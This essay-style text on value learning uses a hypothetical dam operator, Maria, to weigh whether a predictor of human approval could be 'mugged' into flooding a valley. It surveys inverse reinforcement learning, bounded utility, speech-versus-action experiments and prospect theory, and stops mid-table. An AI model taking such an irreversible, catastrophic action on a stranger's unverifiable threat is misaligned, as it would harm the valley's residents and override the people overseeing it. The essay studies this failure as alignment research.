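Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells the story with a promise in place of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. In return, the mugger offers to use magic to give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the offer is honest, so the expected return is 100 happy days for the loss of one, and he hands over the wallet. He has said beforehand that his utility is unbounded and that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, but the deal involves only finite quantities.

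In both stories the victim does the calculation himself. An act-based agent could have sensible beliefs about simulators and still open the gates, because the mugging takes place inside its model of Maria. The real Maria would most likely delete the message. Yudkowsky expected that he and his readers would react in much the same way, and would probably "wave off the whole matter with a laugh".

Christiano used a similar story against the objection. He asked whether his opponents were imagining a predictor that expects people to explain that killing everyone is right because a hostile superintelligence is probably simulating us and will torture us if we refuse. He also argued that a value system open to mugging "behaves badly literally all of the time". Every act carries tiny chances of vast stakes, even without a mugger. For example, some possible being might reward Maria with 10¹⁰⁰ happy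 days for ordering the fish. A model that took all such chances into account would predict that people make very strange choices at dinner, and training would soon eliminate it.

This is a strong argument against a model of Maria with unbounded values and a prior that covers every describable possibility. It is a weaker argument against the model at the dam. That model has a largest stake of 10¹² units and may include simulators only when somebody mentions one, so its predictions about inspections and dinners are as good as any other model's. The failure also doesn't require a simulator, since a report that drowning the valley would slightly lower the risk of a terrible epidemic could supply the same *p* and *L*.

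How to fix the model depends on whether the stranger makes a threat or a promise. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post, argues that the threat version is no longer a problem for anyone who commits in advance to ignore all blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides. If Maria has such a policy, a model that calculates each case afresh is wrong about what she would do, and correcting that error keeps the gates shut. The same correction doesn't help with Bostrom's mugger, who offers a trade. If the man at the dam promised his simulated people paradise instead of threatening them with torture, the model would have to get Maria's prior or her values right.

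### Putting a limit on the stakes

One remedy for the mugging is to bound utility, so that no outcome can be worse than some fixed amount. Suppose the model of Maria caps any loss at 10¹⁰ units. At a probability of one in a million, the man's threat contributes at most 10,000 units, well below the 100,000 for the people in the valley. The model then predicts that she would keep the gates shut.

With a bound of 10¹² units, however, the gates open as before. The threshold in this example is 10¹¹, and a different threat would change it. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* objects that bounds in general are arbitrary and that the mugging still works if the bound is wide enough. Another contributor notes that the standard theorem about utility, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, does not imply that utility is bounded. The theorem proves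 only that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if to maximise the expectation of some utility function.

Someone who designs an agent from scratch can simply choose a bound for it. A predictor has to find out where Maria's bound lies, if she has one, and her record is no help. Suppose losses lose weight smoothly as they approach the bound *B*:

felt loss = *B* × (1 − exp(−loss / *B*))

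With *B* at 10¹⁰, a flood that does 10,000 units of damage counts as 9,999.995. No real set of choices could reveal that difference.

A bound stops very small chances of enormous harm from dominating the model's predictions, but if the bound is too low, the size of the harm barely affects those predictions. If *B* is 100,000, for example, the model still gives the right answer for both inspections. But losing the valley, at 100,000 units, now counts as about 63,000, and losing 10¹² units counts as 100,000. The model would therefore predict that Maria prefers a 60% chance of the larger loss to the certain loss of the valley, although the larger loss is ten million times as great.

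### What behaviour leaves open

The dam is only one invented case, but there is also theory on how much a person's actions can reveal about her values. It comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to infer what an agent wants, usually in the form of a reward function, from what it does.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and still found that many reward functions would explain it. The most extreme one gives every outcome a reward of zero. An agent with that reward is indifferent between all possible actions, so any action is optimal and the reward fits every choice Maria has ever made.

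Ng and Russell suggested rules of thumb for choosing among the candidate rewards. One was to prefer a reward that makes the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. Another, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes, was to add a penalty that leaves only a few situations with any reward. Engineers have got usable answers from these rules. But the second is worrying in the case of the dam, because it favours the simplest reward, which leaves out the people in the valley if none of Maria's past choices affected them.

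People don't always choose optimally, and allowing for this makes the problem worse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and lapses. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the behaviour regardless.

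Maria's habit of booking quiet restaurants, for example, has several possible explanations. She may like quiet and be fairly good at getting it. She may want nothing and book by rote. She may want only to make exactly the bookings she makes, and be perfectly rational. Or she may hate quiet and always choose what she likes least.

The usual solution is to prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, and they show that this does not help. If we start with the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour, a few extra lines can run the planner on the reward to produce the behaviour, and a few more can turn the behaviour into one of the absurd pairs, such as the Maria who books by rote. The programs for the absurd pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest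 program. The Maria who hates quiet is about as simple as the Maria who likes it, because she needs only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner.

These proofs assume a programming language in which the extra lines are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language "reasonable", and admit that the word has no settled definition. They also conjecture, without proof, that the true description of a person is longer than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human errors are intricate. For example, just seeing an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine, and a true description of her would have to include how much more. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation will supply them. People judge one another's motives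 with some success, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and this assumption matters more for Yudkowsky's objection. All four descriptions of Maria then predict the same bookings in every situation, so a system that only has to predict her can use any of them. The ambiguity is a problem for a designer who wants to extract Maria's values and pursue them without her mistakes. The result alone does not show that any system would predict her wrongly.

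This matters for prediction when the observer has seen only part of Maria's behaviour. Suppose she has ignored every crank letter that reached the dam. One model might attribute this to judgment and predict that she would ignore the simulator too. Another might attribute it to laziness, a planning error that did little harm while the stakes were small, and predict that she would act when 10¹² units were at stake. Both models fit her record, but they explain it with different combinations of values, beliefs and errors.

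### Accurate predictions from the wrong values

A learner usually has to assume one account of how people turn wants into actions, and that account will be wrong in places. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, describe several ways these errors distort the values it infers. Suppose someone walks to a café and finds it closed. If the learner assumes that she knew the opening hours, it infers that she wanted a walk. If it wrongly assumes that she had some other option, it infers that she preferred not to take it.

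They also simulated a learner watching a procrastinator. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. A rational person who cared about the task would do it on the first day, so after six days a learner that assumes rationality with random noise is very confident that Alice doesn't care. When she does the work, the learner attributes the whole sequence to heavy noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. A second learner, which allows for hyperbolic discounting (giving too much weight to the immediate future), never becomes confident that she doesn't care. The simulation covers only one bias in a very simple setting, but it shows that a wrong assumption can make a learner more confident in the wrong values as evidence comes in.

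Measuring predictive accuracy does not reliably reveal the error either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks will predict her correctly 99% of the time. One that models her as pursuing the later goal could do better, but it may do worse if it has a detail of her plan slightly wrong. Training would then favour the system that is wrong about her values.

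They raise the objection that a closer look at how she works might show that she is aiming at something, and that a finer measure of accuracy would favour a learner that detected this. They reply that such hopes have failed before. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet for years the language models that best predicted the next word treated text as little more than a sequence of words.

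In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate work out how much error of this kind a learner can tolerate. They call a learner robust to an error if the best behaviour is the same under the reward it infers as under the person's real reward. They assume that a real reward exists, that there are finitely many situations and actions, and that the learner has unlimited data.

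A learner that assumes people are perfectly optimal may infer the wrong reward if they deviate from that assumption even slightly. A learner that assumes people are noisy maximisers can tolerate more error. It infers a reward whose best behaviour is also best under the person's true reward, provided that in each situation the person takes the best actions more often than any others. The person's mistakes don't have to follow the pattern of noise in the model. But Alice, who does the wrong thing on most days, doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a commuter who always takes the longer route. Under a stricter standard, the inferred reward must rank all courses of action correctly, including the bad ones. The only error the second learner can then tolerate is a wrong estimate of how noisy the person is.

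None of the usual models is robust to mistakes about the effects of the person's actions or about how steeply she discounts the future. In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild mistakes about how people behave can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Why familiar cases hide the problem

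A predictor can work well for years while attributing the wrong values to someone, because many different rewards imply the same behaviour in every situation it has to predict. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a version of this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the person is a noisy maximiser, all the rewards that perfectly fit her behaviour rank every course of action in the same order, as long as her actions keep having the effects they had while the predictor was observing her. The predictor cannot tell which of these rewards is hers, but it doesn't need to while that condition holds.

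The guarantee no longer holds when the effects of actions change. Suppose Maria's usual café seats her by the window half the time and by the kitchen half the time, and her visits show that the place is worth 5 units to her on average. She might value the window at 10 and the kitchen at 0, or the window at 4 and the kitchen at 6. Both accounts predict every visit. Then the café starts taking bookings for the window, and another café worth 6 to her opens nearby. The first account predicts that she will book the window, and the second predicts that she will go to the other café.

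A small change is enough. A window worth 1,000,005 units and a kitchen table worth −999,995 also average 5, but if the chance of a window seat rises from 50% to 51%, a visit is worth 20,005. Skalse and Abate prove that if what actions lead to changes even slightly, two rewards can both fit the old behaviour and be as far apart in the new setting as their measure allows. They prove the same for a small change in how steeply the person discounts the future. In 2022 they had supposed that a learner whose assumptions were nearly right on these points would infer a nearly right reward, but they left the question for later work.

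Outcomes the learner never observed are even less constrained, because it can give them any value without affecting the fit. For example, nothing Maria did at the dam ever drowned the valley or was likely to, so the value of 100 units a life came from the learner's own assumptions.

These theorems show that a learner can go wrong, not that it usually will. They allow any reward function, including one that treats a table by the kitchen as a disaster, which no sensible learner would take seriously at the start. Skalse and Abate note that some of their negative results may not hold if the learner can restrict the candidate reward functions in advance. More varied data would also help. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for a perfectly rational agent, the ambiguity that matters would disappear if an observer could watch the agent under every possible arrangement of causes and effects. Nobody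 can watch Maria under all of them, but a predictor that has seen millions of people in very different circumstances has to guess less. If people make systematic mistakes, varied data alone will not separate those mistakes from their values, but it will leave fewer situations that are new to the predictor.

### Whose beliefs should the machine use?

Abram Demski drew a distinction that bears on the prior in the dam example. Suppose that a machine knows a person's values exactly. It could still serve them in two ways. It could choose the action that is best by her values and its own beliefs:

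Σ P_machine(*o* if *a*) × U_person(*o*)

Or it could use her beliefs as well as her values:

Σ P_person(*o* if *a*) × U_person(*o*)

Demski associated the first sum with value learning. He called the second policy approval, then renamed it policy alignment because the old name sounded too much like approval-directed agents. At the dam, suppose the machine and Maria both value a life at 100 units and the threatened loss at 10¹², but the machine puts *p* at one in a million and Maria puts it at one in 10⁸. The machine opens the gates if it uses the first sum, even though it is right about what she values. It keeps them shut if it uses the second, which is what she would want.

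Demski prefers the second sum partly because choices do not separate beliefs from values. A model that gives the threat a probability of one in a million and a loss of 10¹² units predicts the same choices about the gates as one that uses one in 10⁸ and 10¹⁴ units, since the expected gain is 1,000,000 either way. Demski cites a general result by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker that even a complete list of what an agent would choose, including in hypothetical cases, leaves some freedom to change its probabilities and adjust its utilities to compensate. The second sum gives the same recommendation whichever of these combinations a learner picks, but the first does not, because it discards the person's probabilities and keeps the utilities that went with them.

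An obvious objection is that people's beliefs are often poor. A commenter on Demski's post imagined a machine that has the winning lottery numbers, and argued that it should buy the ticket even if its owner, who doesn't know it has them, would rather it didn't. Demski replied that the owner's beliefs include beliefs about the machine. If she thinks it is reliable about lotteries, she will favour a policy of letting it buy tickets when it is sure, and if she has no reason to think so, she is right to object. The same reasoning would let Maria's program act on its flood forecasts, which she has checked many times, but not on its conclusions about who runs the universe. It would also make the program ignore a true and urgent warning on any subject where she had not yet learned to trust it.

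An act-based agent is meant to fall on the side of this distinction that Demski prefers, since it predicts Maria's judgment and does not replace it. Demski conceded that such a machine still needs its own beliefs to estimate hers, and that it goes wrong if the estimate is bad. Yudkowsky, in his objection, describes such a bad estimate. Maria has probably never said or done anything that shows how likely she thinks it is that a stranger controls the universe. Without that evidence, a predictor may use its own probability in place of hers, and if it does, it will open the gates just as a value learner would.

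## What do people's words add to their choices?

The maximiser model at the dam could learn only from Maria's choices, whereas a predictor trained on a large body of text can also learn from what people say about choices, including many that nobody has ever faced. Maria may never have mentioned strangers who claim to run the universe, but many other people have. Christiano based his main reply to Yudkowsky on this kind of evidence.

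Christiano pointed out that people had already described this kind of error, and he expected them to discuss it in much more detail by the time it mattered. They had also observed that people won't endorse irreversible and possibly catastrophic acts without checking with others first. He argued that a predictor can avoid the mistake just by working out that someone who says "I think X would be a catastrophic mistake" won't do X. He thought this was much easier than modelling a person as a roughly rational planner, since such a model would have to explain what people say anyway. If he is right, the objection's fourth premise fails, because other things the predictor has learned about Maria correct the prediction.

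Her words can also supply information missing from her record at the dam. "I wouldn't trade lives for that" is evidence about her values. "Nobody who sends a message like that is telling the truth" is evidence about her prior, and "I don't give in to threats, whatever he has already set up" is evidence about her counterfactuals. "I'd ring the county before I touched the gates" adds an option that wasn't in the model. People can say these things even about a situation that never comes up, when there are no choices to learn from.

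### What sort of predictor could make the mistake?

Christiano asked what kind of system his opponents had in mind. It might predict people's actions reasonably well but be unable to predict how they would talk about a decision or how others would respond to it. Or it might predict such talk but be unable to distinguish the explanations real people give for real decisions from an invented speech in which Maria explains why drowning the valley was right.

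A system trained only on gate settings or purchases may well be unable to predict what people say, but a language model can, since talk is a large part of what it learns from. So for a system built on a language model, the argument depends on whether the strangeness of the invented explanation counts against the prediction.

What people's words add depends on the order in which the system predicts words and acts. Suppose it first predicts that Maria opens the gates, and then predicts what she says about it. It will supply the least odd justification it can find, but even a very odd one won't change the predicted act. If the system instead predicts her reaction step by step, it starts with her reading the message. She swears, laughs or forwards it to the police, and after any of those it would be very strange for her to open the gates and flood the valley. In a perfectly consistent predictor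 the order makes no difference, because an act and an explanation have the same joint probability whichever is predicted first. But a learned system with separate components for choices and speech may not be consistent.

Christiano also asked how the maximiser model could account for philosophical deliberation. People meet cases that look like Pascal's mugging and argue about them. He could not see how a plausible model of a person would replace her deliberation with a simple general theory.

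Some of what people have written supports him. In 2007 Yudkowsky worked out the expected utility of paying Pascal's mugger and still expected to laugh off the demand. But in Bostrom's version Pascal hands over his wallet, and philosophers sometimes argue for conclusions they would never act on. A predictor therefore has to learn which kinds of statements people act on. Long deliberation also takes a lot of computation to predict step by step, which is why Soares expected predictors to plan towards a goal instead.

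### Counting statements as evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the argument from speech could be and what it depends on. Suppose a predictor starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the maximiser model over a *speech-informed model*, which must predict both a person's choices and what she says about actions, including her reasons, refusals and warnings. The maximiser model has this lead because it is compact and fits Maria's past choices. The predictor then receives five independent statements, from Maria or people like her, that opening the gates in response to such a threat would be a catastrophic mistake.

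The maximiser model represents Maria as someone who would open the gates, so it gives each statement a probability of only 0.1. The speech-informed model gives each one 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, once for each statement:

(0.5 / 0.1)⁵ = 5⁵ = 3,125

The odds were 100 to 1 against the speech-informed model and are now 3,125 to 100, or about 31 to 1, in its favour. If the maximiser model assigns a 100% probability to Maria opening the gates and the speech-informed model assigns 0%, the predictor's probability of a flood drops from 99% to about 3%.

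Now suppose the maximiser model treats speech as a separate act, which people choose for its social effects. Maria wants her neighbours to trust her and doesn't want her colleagues to worry, so she would call flooding the valley unthinkable whether or not she would do it. This version of the model also assigns each statement a probability of 0.5, so the ratio is 1, the odds stay at 100 to 1, and the predictor still forecasts a flood.

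| Probability that the maximiser model gives each statement | Odds after five statements | Statements needed to reverse the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 to 1 for the speech-informed model | 3 |
| 0.4 | 33 to 1 for the maximiser model | 21 |
| 0.5 | 100 to 1 for the maximiser model | No number is enough |

The middle row is encouraging for Christiano. If the maximiser model is even slightly worse at predicting speech, a few dozen statements will be enough to reject it, and a language model learns from vastly more than that. Many of those statements will repeat one another. Five people quoting the same newspaper column count for little more than one, and a single factor of 5 would leave the odds at 20 to 1 for the maximiser model. But there are enough statements to reject the maximiser model even with a great deal of repetition.

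The bottom row is the difficulty, because two models can describe speech equally well and differ only in whether a person's words bear on what she does. The learner can't tell these models apart by observing more speech. It needs to see what people do when they say one thing and the maximiser's calculation points to another.

Everyday life supplies such cases. After an airline loses her suitcase, Maria swears never to fly with it again. Her earlier bookings suggest that she will take the cheapest flight, which is theirs, and she pays more to go with someone else. Suppose the learner sees 20 cases like this and Maria keeps her word in 14 of them. A model that ties speech to action gives her a 0.7 chance of keeping it each time, and a model that ignores her words gives 0.1. Each kept word multiplies the odds by 7, and each broken one divides them by 3:

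7¹⁴ / 3⁶ ≈ 930 million

That turns odds of 100 to 1 against the first model into odds of about 9 million to 1 in its favour, even though Maria broke her word nearly a third of the time. Christiano's argument depends on people's words predicting their acts better than the maximiser's calculation does when the two conflict, which is possible even if people are unreliable.

A defender of the objection could reply that the maximiser model can take Maria's remark about the airline as evidence about her values, lower the value it assigns to flying with them, and still treat her as a maximiser. It would then predict all 20 cases well. In the dam case, the same model, told that drowning the valley is a catastrophe, would raise the value it assigns to a life. In the earlier example, that change keeps the gates shut only if the value rises more than tenfold, and it does not correct the prior or the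 counterfactuals. When Maria calls something a catastrophic mistake, she is judging the whole act, so a learner that uses her judgment only to change one term of the sum loses most of what she said.

### Do people do what they say?

A predictor should weigh such verdicts according to how well people's words match their actions. Psychologists have tested this with versions of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

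Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students a real choice of this kind. Each student entered a laboratory that held two cages wired to a shock machine, one with five mice in it and one with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. (The mice never received a shock. Students gave an average probability of 55% that they wouldn't, and only 12 were certain of it.)

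Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the same dilemma, and 34% of them said they would not press it.

Both groups came from the same pool of students, so the two figures put a rough ceiling on how well a stated refusal could predict a real one in this dilemma. Even if everyone who left the button alone in the laboratory would also have said on paper that they wouldn't press it, only 16 of every 34 people who said so, or 47%, would really have left it alone.

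The students in the laboratory had also answered ten standard dilemmas online a week or two earlier. Those who were more willing to sacrifice one for many in the dilemmas were not significantly more likely to press the real button, but they had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable making it.

The mismatch is awkward for Christiano because people did harm more readily than they said they would. Bostyn and colleagues cite earlier work with similar results. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, found that people were more willing to hurt someone for money in a real situation than in an imagined one. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, found signs that people sacrifice one person to save several more often in virtual reality than on paper. One explanation that Bostyn and colleagues consider is that people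 answer hypothetical questions partly to look good. In a maximiser model that treats speech as a social act, people have the same motive for everything they say.

The finding about prediction is weaker than it first looked. Critics pointed out that although answers to the standard dilemmas predicted people's hypothetical choice but not their real one, the difference between these two results was not statistically significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted this and agreed that the study had far too few participants to settle the comparison.

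A later experiment used people instead of mice. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, describes three people sitting silently with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them will get a painful shock unless the participant redirects it to the third. The shocks were real, and an early summary of the research, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, gives the number of participants as 438. According to *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did, unlike in the mouse experiment.

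Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. A model that only adds up shocks would predict the same decision both times, so the switches would look like noise. The participants' stated reasons explained the switches, which would have been unclear from the choices alone.

The experiment with mice also doesn't show that people become maximisers when the victims are real. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) object to the common practice of labelling one response "utilitarian" and inferring that the person must have reasoned that way. They note that a simple change in response bias (how readily someone picks one option over the other) could explain why more people pressed the button in the laboratory.

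These experiments suggest that people's words loosely predict their acts in dilemmas that divide people and where harm follows whatever they do. They are poor evidence about acts that almost everyone condemns, which are the ones Christiano had in mind. A student who says she wouldn't shock one mouse to spare five is making a close call. There is less reason to expect Maria to change her mind at the gates, because whether to drown a valley on the strength of an anonymous message isn't a close call for her.

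The gap between what people say and what they do matters even for an approval-directed agent, which only has to predict Maria's rating. The rating is something she says, but it also decides what happens to the valley, so it is more like pressing the button than answering a questionnaire about trolleys. A predictor that learned about approval mainly from casual remarks would be learning from the wrong kind of evidence. It would also find very few examples of people approving or refusing something catastrophic when their answer decided the outcome.

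### Predicting people from their own accounts

A more direct test is to give a predictor someone's own words and see which of their answers and actions it can predict. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and they have since rerun the analysis with a 2026 language model. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, on subjects from childhood to experiences of arrest. The participants then answered survey questions about their attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which shows how consistent each person's answers and choices are.

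The researchers gave the language model, Claude Opus 5.5, different amounts of information about each person and told it to answer as that person would. For the survey questions, they withheld the answers it had to predict.

| What the prediction came from | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
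| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

An earlier version of the study became known for the claim that its simulated people were 85% accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this meant the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own, and cautions that matching questionnaire answers is a narrow kind of likeness. By the same calculation, the best result in the table is about 92%.

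So what people said in interviews was a good guide to their survey answers. Some of this was simple retrieval, since the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten. They gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Christiano's reply depends on a predictor making inferences of this kind, from what a person has said to a case she hasn't discussed.

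The same two hours of conversation with each person did not improve the model's predictions of how people would play five games involving money. In one of them, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone who has no say. The model's error across the five games was no lower than the 0.28 it would have got by guessing the group's average choice for everybody.

The simulated players also favoured the choice that earned the most more strongly than real participants did. Park and colleagues call this hyper-rationality, and earlier researchers had found it in other simulations of people. On their measure, the real participants scored 0.013, compared with 0.042 for simulations given only demographic facts and 0.043 for those also given interviews and surveys. The extra information roughly halved the seven other distortions they measured, such as exaggerated links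 between people's attitudes, but had no measurable effect on this one. When they trained a smaller model on other participants' answers and choices, it simulated people as too generous instead, and gave nearly everyone the same answer in the games.

This pattern resembles the version of the maximiser model that treats speech as a separate act. The predictor's account of what people say got better, while its account of what they do with money stayed too close to calculation. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how their values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding records of what people actually do. (Three of them co-founded a company that develops simulations of people, so they had no obvious motive to play up the failure.)

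This is still quite different from the failure that Yudkowsky described. Maximising expected utility doesn't always mean earning the most money, because a player who enjoys giving can maximise her utility by giving. The interview also followed a script about people's lives, with no questions about how they would play these games, whereas Christiano's rule starts from a statement about the act itself. Researchers could test this rule by asking people in advance what they would never do in each game, giving those statements to the predictor, and seeing whether its errors shrink. If they didn't, that would weaken his reply, at least for small sums of money.

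### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A broader version of this question arose once language models could discuss right and wrong sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that the models' success should change the minds of Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Barnett separated two problems. One is to specify a function that rates how good or bad an outcome is, about as well as an ordinary person would. The other is to get an AI to care about those ratings. He claimed that people at the institute had once expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was well on the way to solving the first, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good or bad and usually get a reasonable answer. He thought this went beyond merely understanding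 human values, because an AI that understood them might still lie or stay silent about them.

He supported the historical claim with old essays and talks. In one essay, Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for his mother to be far from a burning building. The wish leaves out that he wants her alive and unhurt, and much else he values. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene a fairly realistic picture of AI, and his first explanation of what went wrong was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

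The usual reply, which Barnett summarised in what he called a rough caricature, is that an AI could know what people value and not act on it, and that the fear was never about whether AI would understand people. Soares had written that most of the problem lay in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and much less in choosing what to point it at. Barnett agreed that nobody at the institute had expected AI to fail to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them. But he complained that people there had also said that specifying values was a serious difficulty, and now spoke as if they hadn't.

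Bensinger conceded part of the point, saying that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language so well before it could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". On that view, a machine that could follow a conversation about ethics would arrive too late for anyone to use it as a source of human judgment. That expectation was wrong, which matters because Christiano's argument from speech works only if the predictor understands what people say before it can do anything catastrophic.

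One objection to Barnett still has force. A function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person may be good enough for answering questions but not for guiding a machine that searches hard for the highest-scoring plan. The search will favour plans that the function overrates, as it does in the maximiser model.

Unlike the machines in those essays, an act-based agent doesn't need to want what Maria wants. If it predicts her judgment correctly, and the predictor has no goals of its own, that knowledge guides its actions as caring would in another design. Since knowledge is what matters for this kind of system, Barnett's evidence counts against Yudkowsky's objection more directly than the standard reply allows.

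What a system learns from people's words helps only if the system uses it when predicting what Maria would approve. A language model can answer correctly that drowning a valley is monstrous and still rely on something else it has learned when it predicts her decision at the gates. Park and colleagues found a mild case of this, in which interviews improved their model's predictions of people's opinions but not of their behaviour. Designers could try to address this by having the system also predict what Maria would say about her choice the next morning to someone from the valley. If the two predictions conflicted, the system would have a reason to wake her up and ask.

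## Which models of human choice carry over to new situations?

Christiano also criticised the maximiser model as a theory of people, writing that expected utility maximisation "basically can't reproduce even a single human decision". If he is right, training on ordinary data would rule out the maximiser model long before a predictor had to work out what Maria would do at the dam.

Taken literally, Christiano's claim is too strong. Most people offered either $10 or $20 take the $20, as the theory predicts. His claim is more defensible if he meant that the theory fails in ways that no choice of values could fix. Economists have known of such failures since the 1950s.

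### Choices that no utility function explains

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices, given here in dollars:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

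Many people pick A in the first choice and B in the second. Let the utility of getting nothing be zero. Then picking A in the first choice means that U($1m) is greater than 0.10 × U($5m) + 0.89 × U($1m), which simplifies to:

0.11 × U($1m) > 0.10 × U($5m)

Picking B in the second choice means exactly the reverse. No utility function satisfies both, however strange the person's values.

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, found the same pattern with smaller, hypothetical sums. Of 95 people, 80% preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so a maximiser would choose the same amount in both. Random noise doesn't explain the result, because a noisy maximiser would still favour the same amount in both pairs.

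An approval-directed agent is supposed to predict what Maria would approve after thinking at length, so it matters whether people stand by these choices. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, made the Allais choices when Allais put them to him, then decided he had made a mistake. If most people did the same, a maximiser model might describe their considered judgments better than their first reactions. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people written arguments for Allais's and Savage's positions, and most of those who had made the Allais choices kept to them.

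Matthew Rabin's 2000 argument is about the size of the stakes. Suppose Maria refuses a coin toss in which she would lose $100 on tails and win $110 on heads, as many people would. Rabin proved that if she maximises the expected utility of her wealth, and would refuse this bet however rich she was, she must also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss for any prize, even a billion dollars.

The proof starts from the only reason this theory allows for her caution, which is that each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. Since she refuses the bet, the next $110 must be worth less to her than the last $100 she owns, and therefore less than 10/11 as much as the last $110 she owns. Each further $110 is likewise worth less than 10/11 as much as the $110 before it, so all her possible winnings together are worth at most 10 times as much as the last $110 she owns. In the other direction,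 each $110 she loses is worth at least a tenth more than the $110 she lost before it. Losing nine of these blocks, or $990, therefore takes away at least about 13.6 times the value of the last $110 she owns, which is more than any prize can make up for.

Unlike the model at the dam, a maximiser model fitted to Maria's small bets would therefore predict far too much caution in her large ones. The error comes from the form of the model, which is a more basic problem than a slightly wrong value or prior. One way to avoid it is to make utility depend on what she gains or loses in a particular bet instead of on her total wealth. Kahneman and Tversky made this change, and the models in the experiments described below also apply utility to the prizes alone.

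### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman published the current version, cumulative prospect theory, in 1992. It keeps the idea of adding up values multiplied by weights, but a person values gains and losses relative to some reference point, and the weights are no longer the probabilities themselves. A gamble that pays *z*₁ with probability *p*, and otherwise a smaller gain *z*₂, is worth:

w(*p*) × v(*z*₁) + (1 − w(*p*)) × v(*z*₂)

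A common choice for the value function v is *z*^α for a gain and −(−*z*)^β for a loss. (The best-known version also makes losses count about twice as much as gains.) A common choice for the weighting function is:

w(*p*) = δ*p*^γ / (δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)

When δ and γ both equal 1, w(*p*) equals *p* and the theory reduces to expected utility. "Cumulative" refers to how the theory treats gambles with more than two prizes, where each prize's weight depends on its rank.

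Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, fitted this formula to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. Each student gave the certainty equivalent of 50 lotteries, meaning the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of the lottery. The best fit had α at 1.02, β at 0.98, δ at 0.5 and γ at 0.525, which gives these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight in the decision |
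|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
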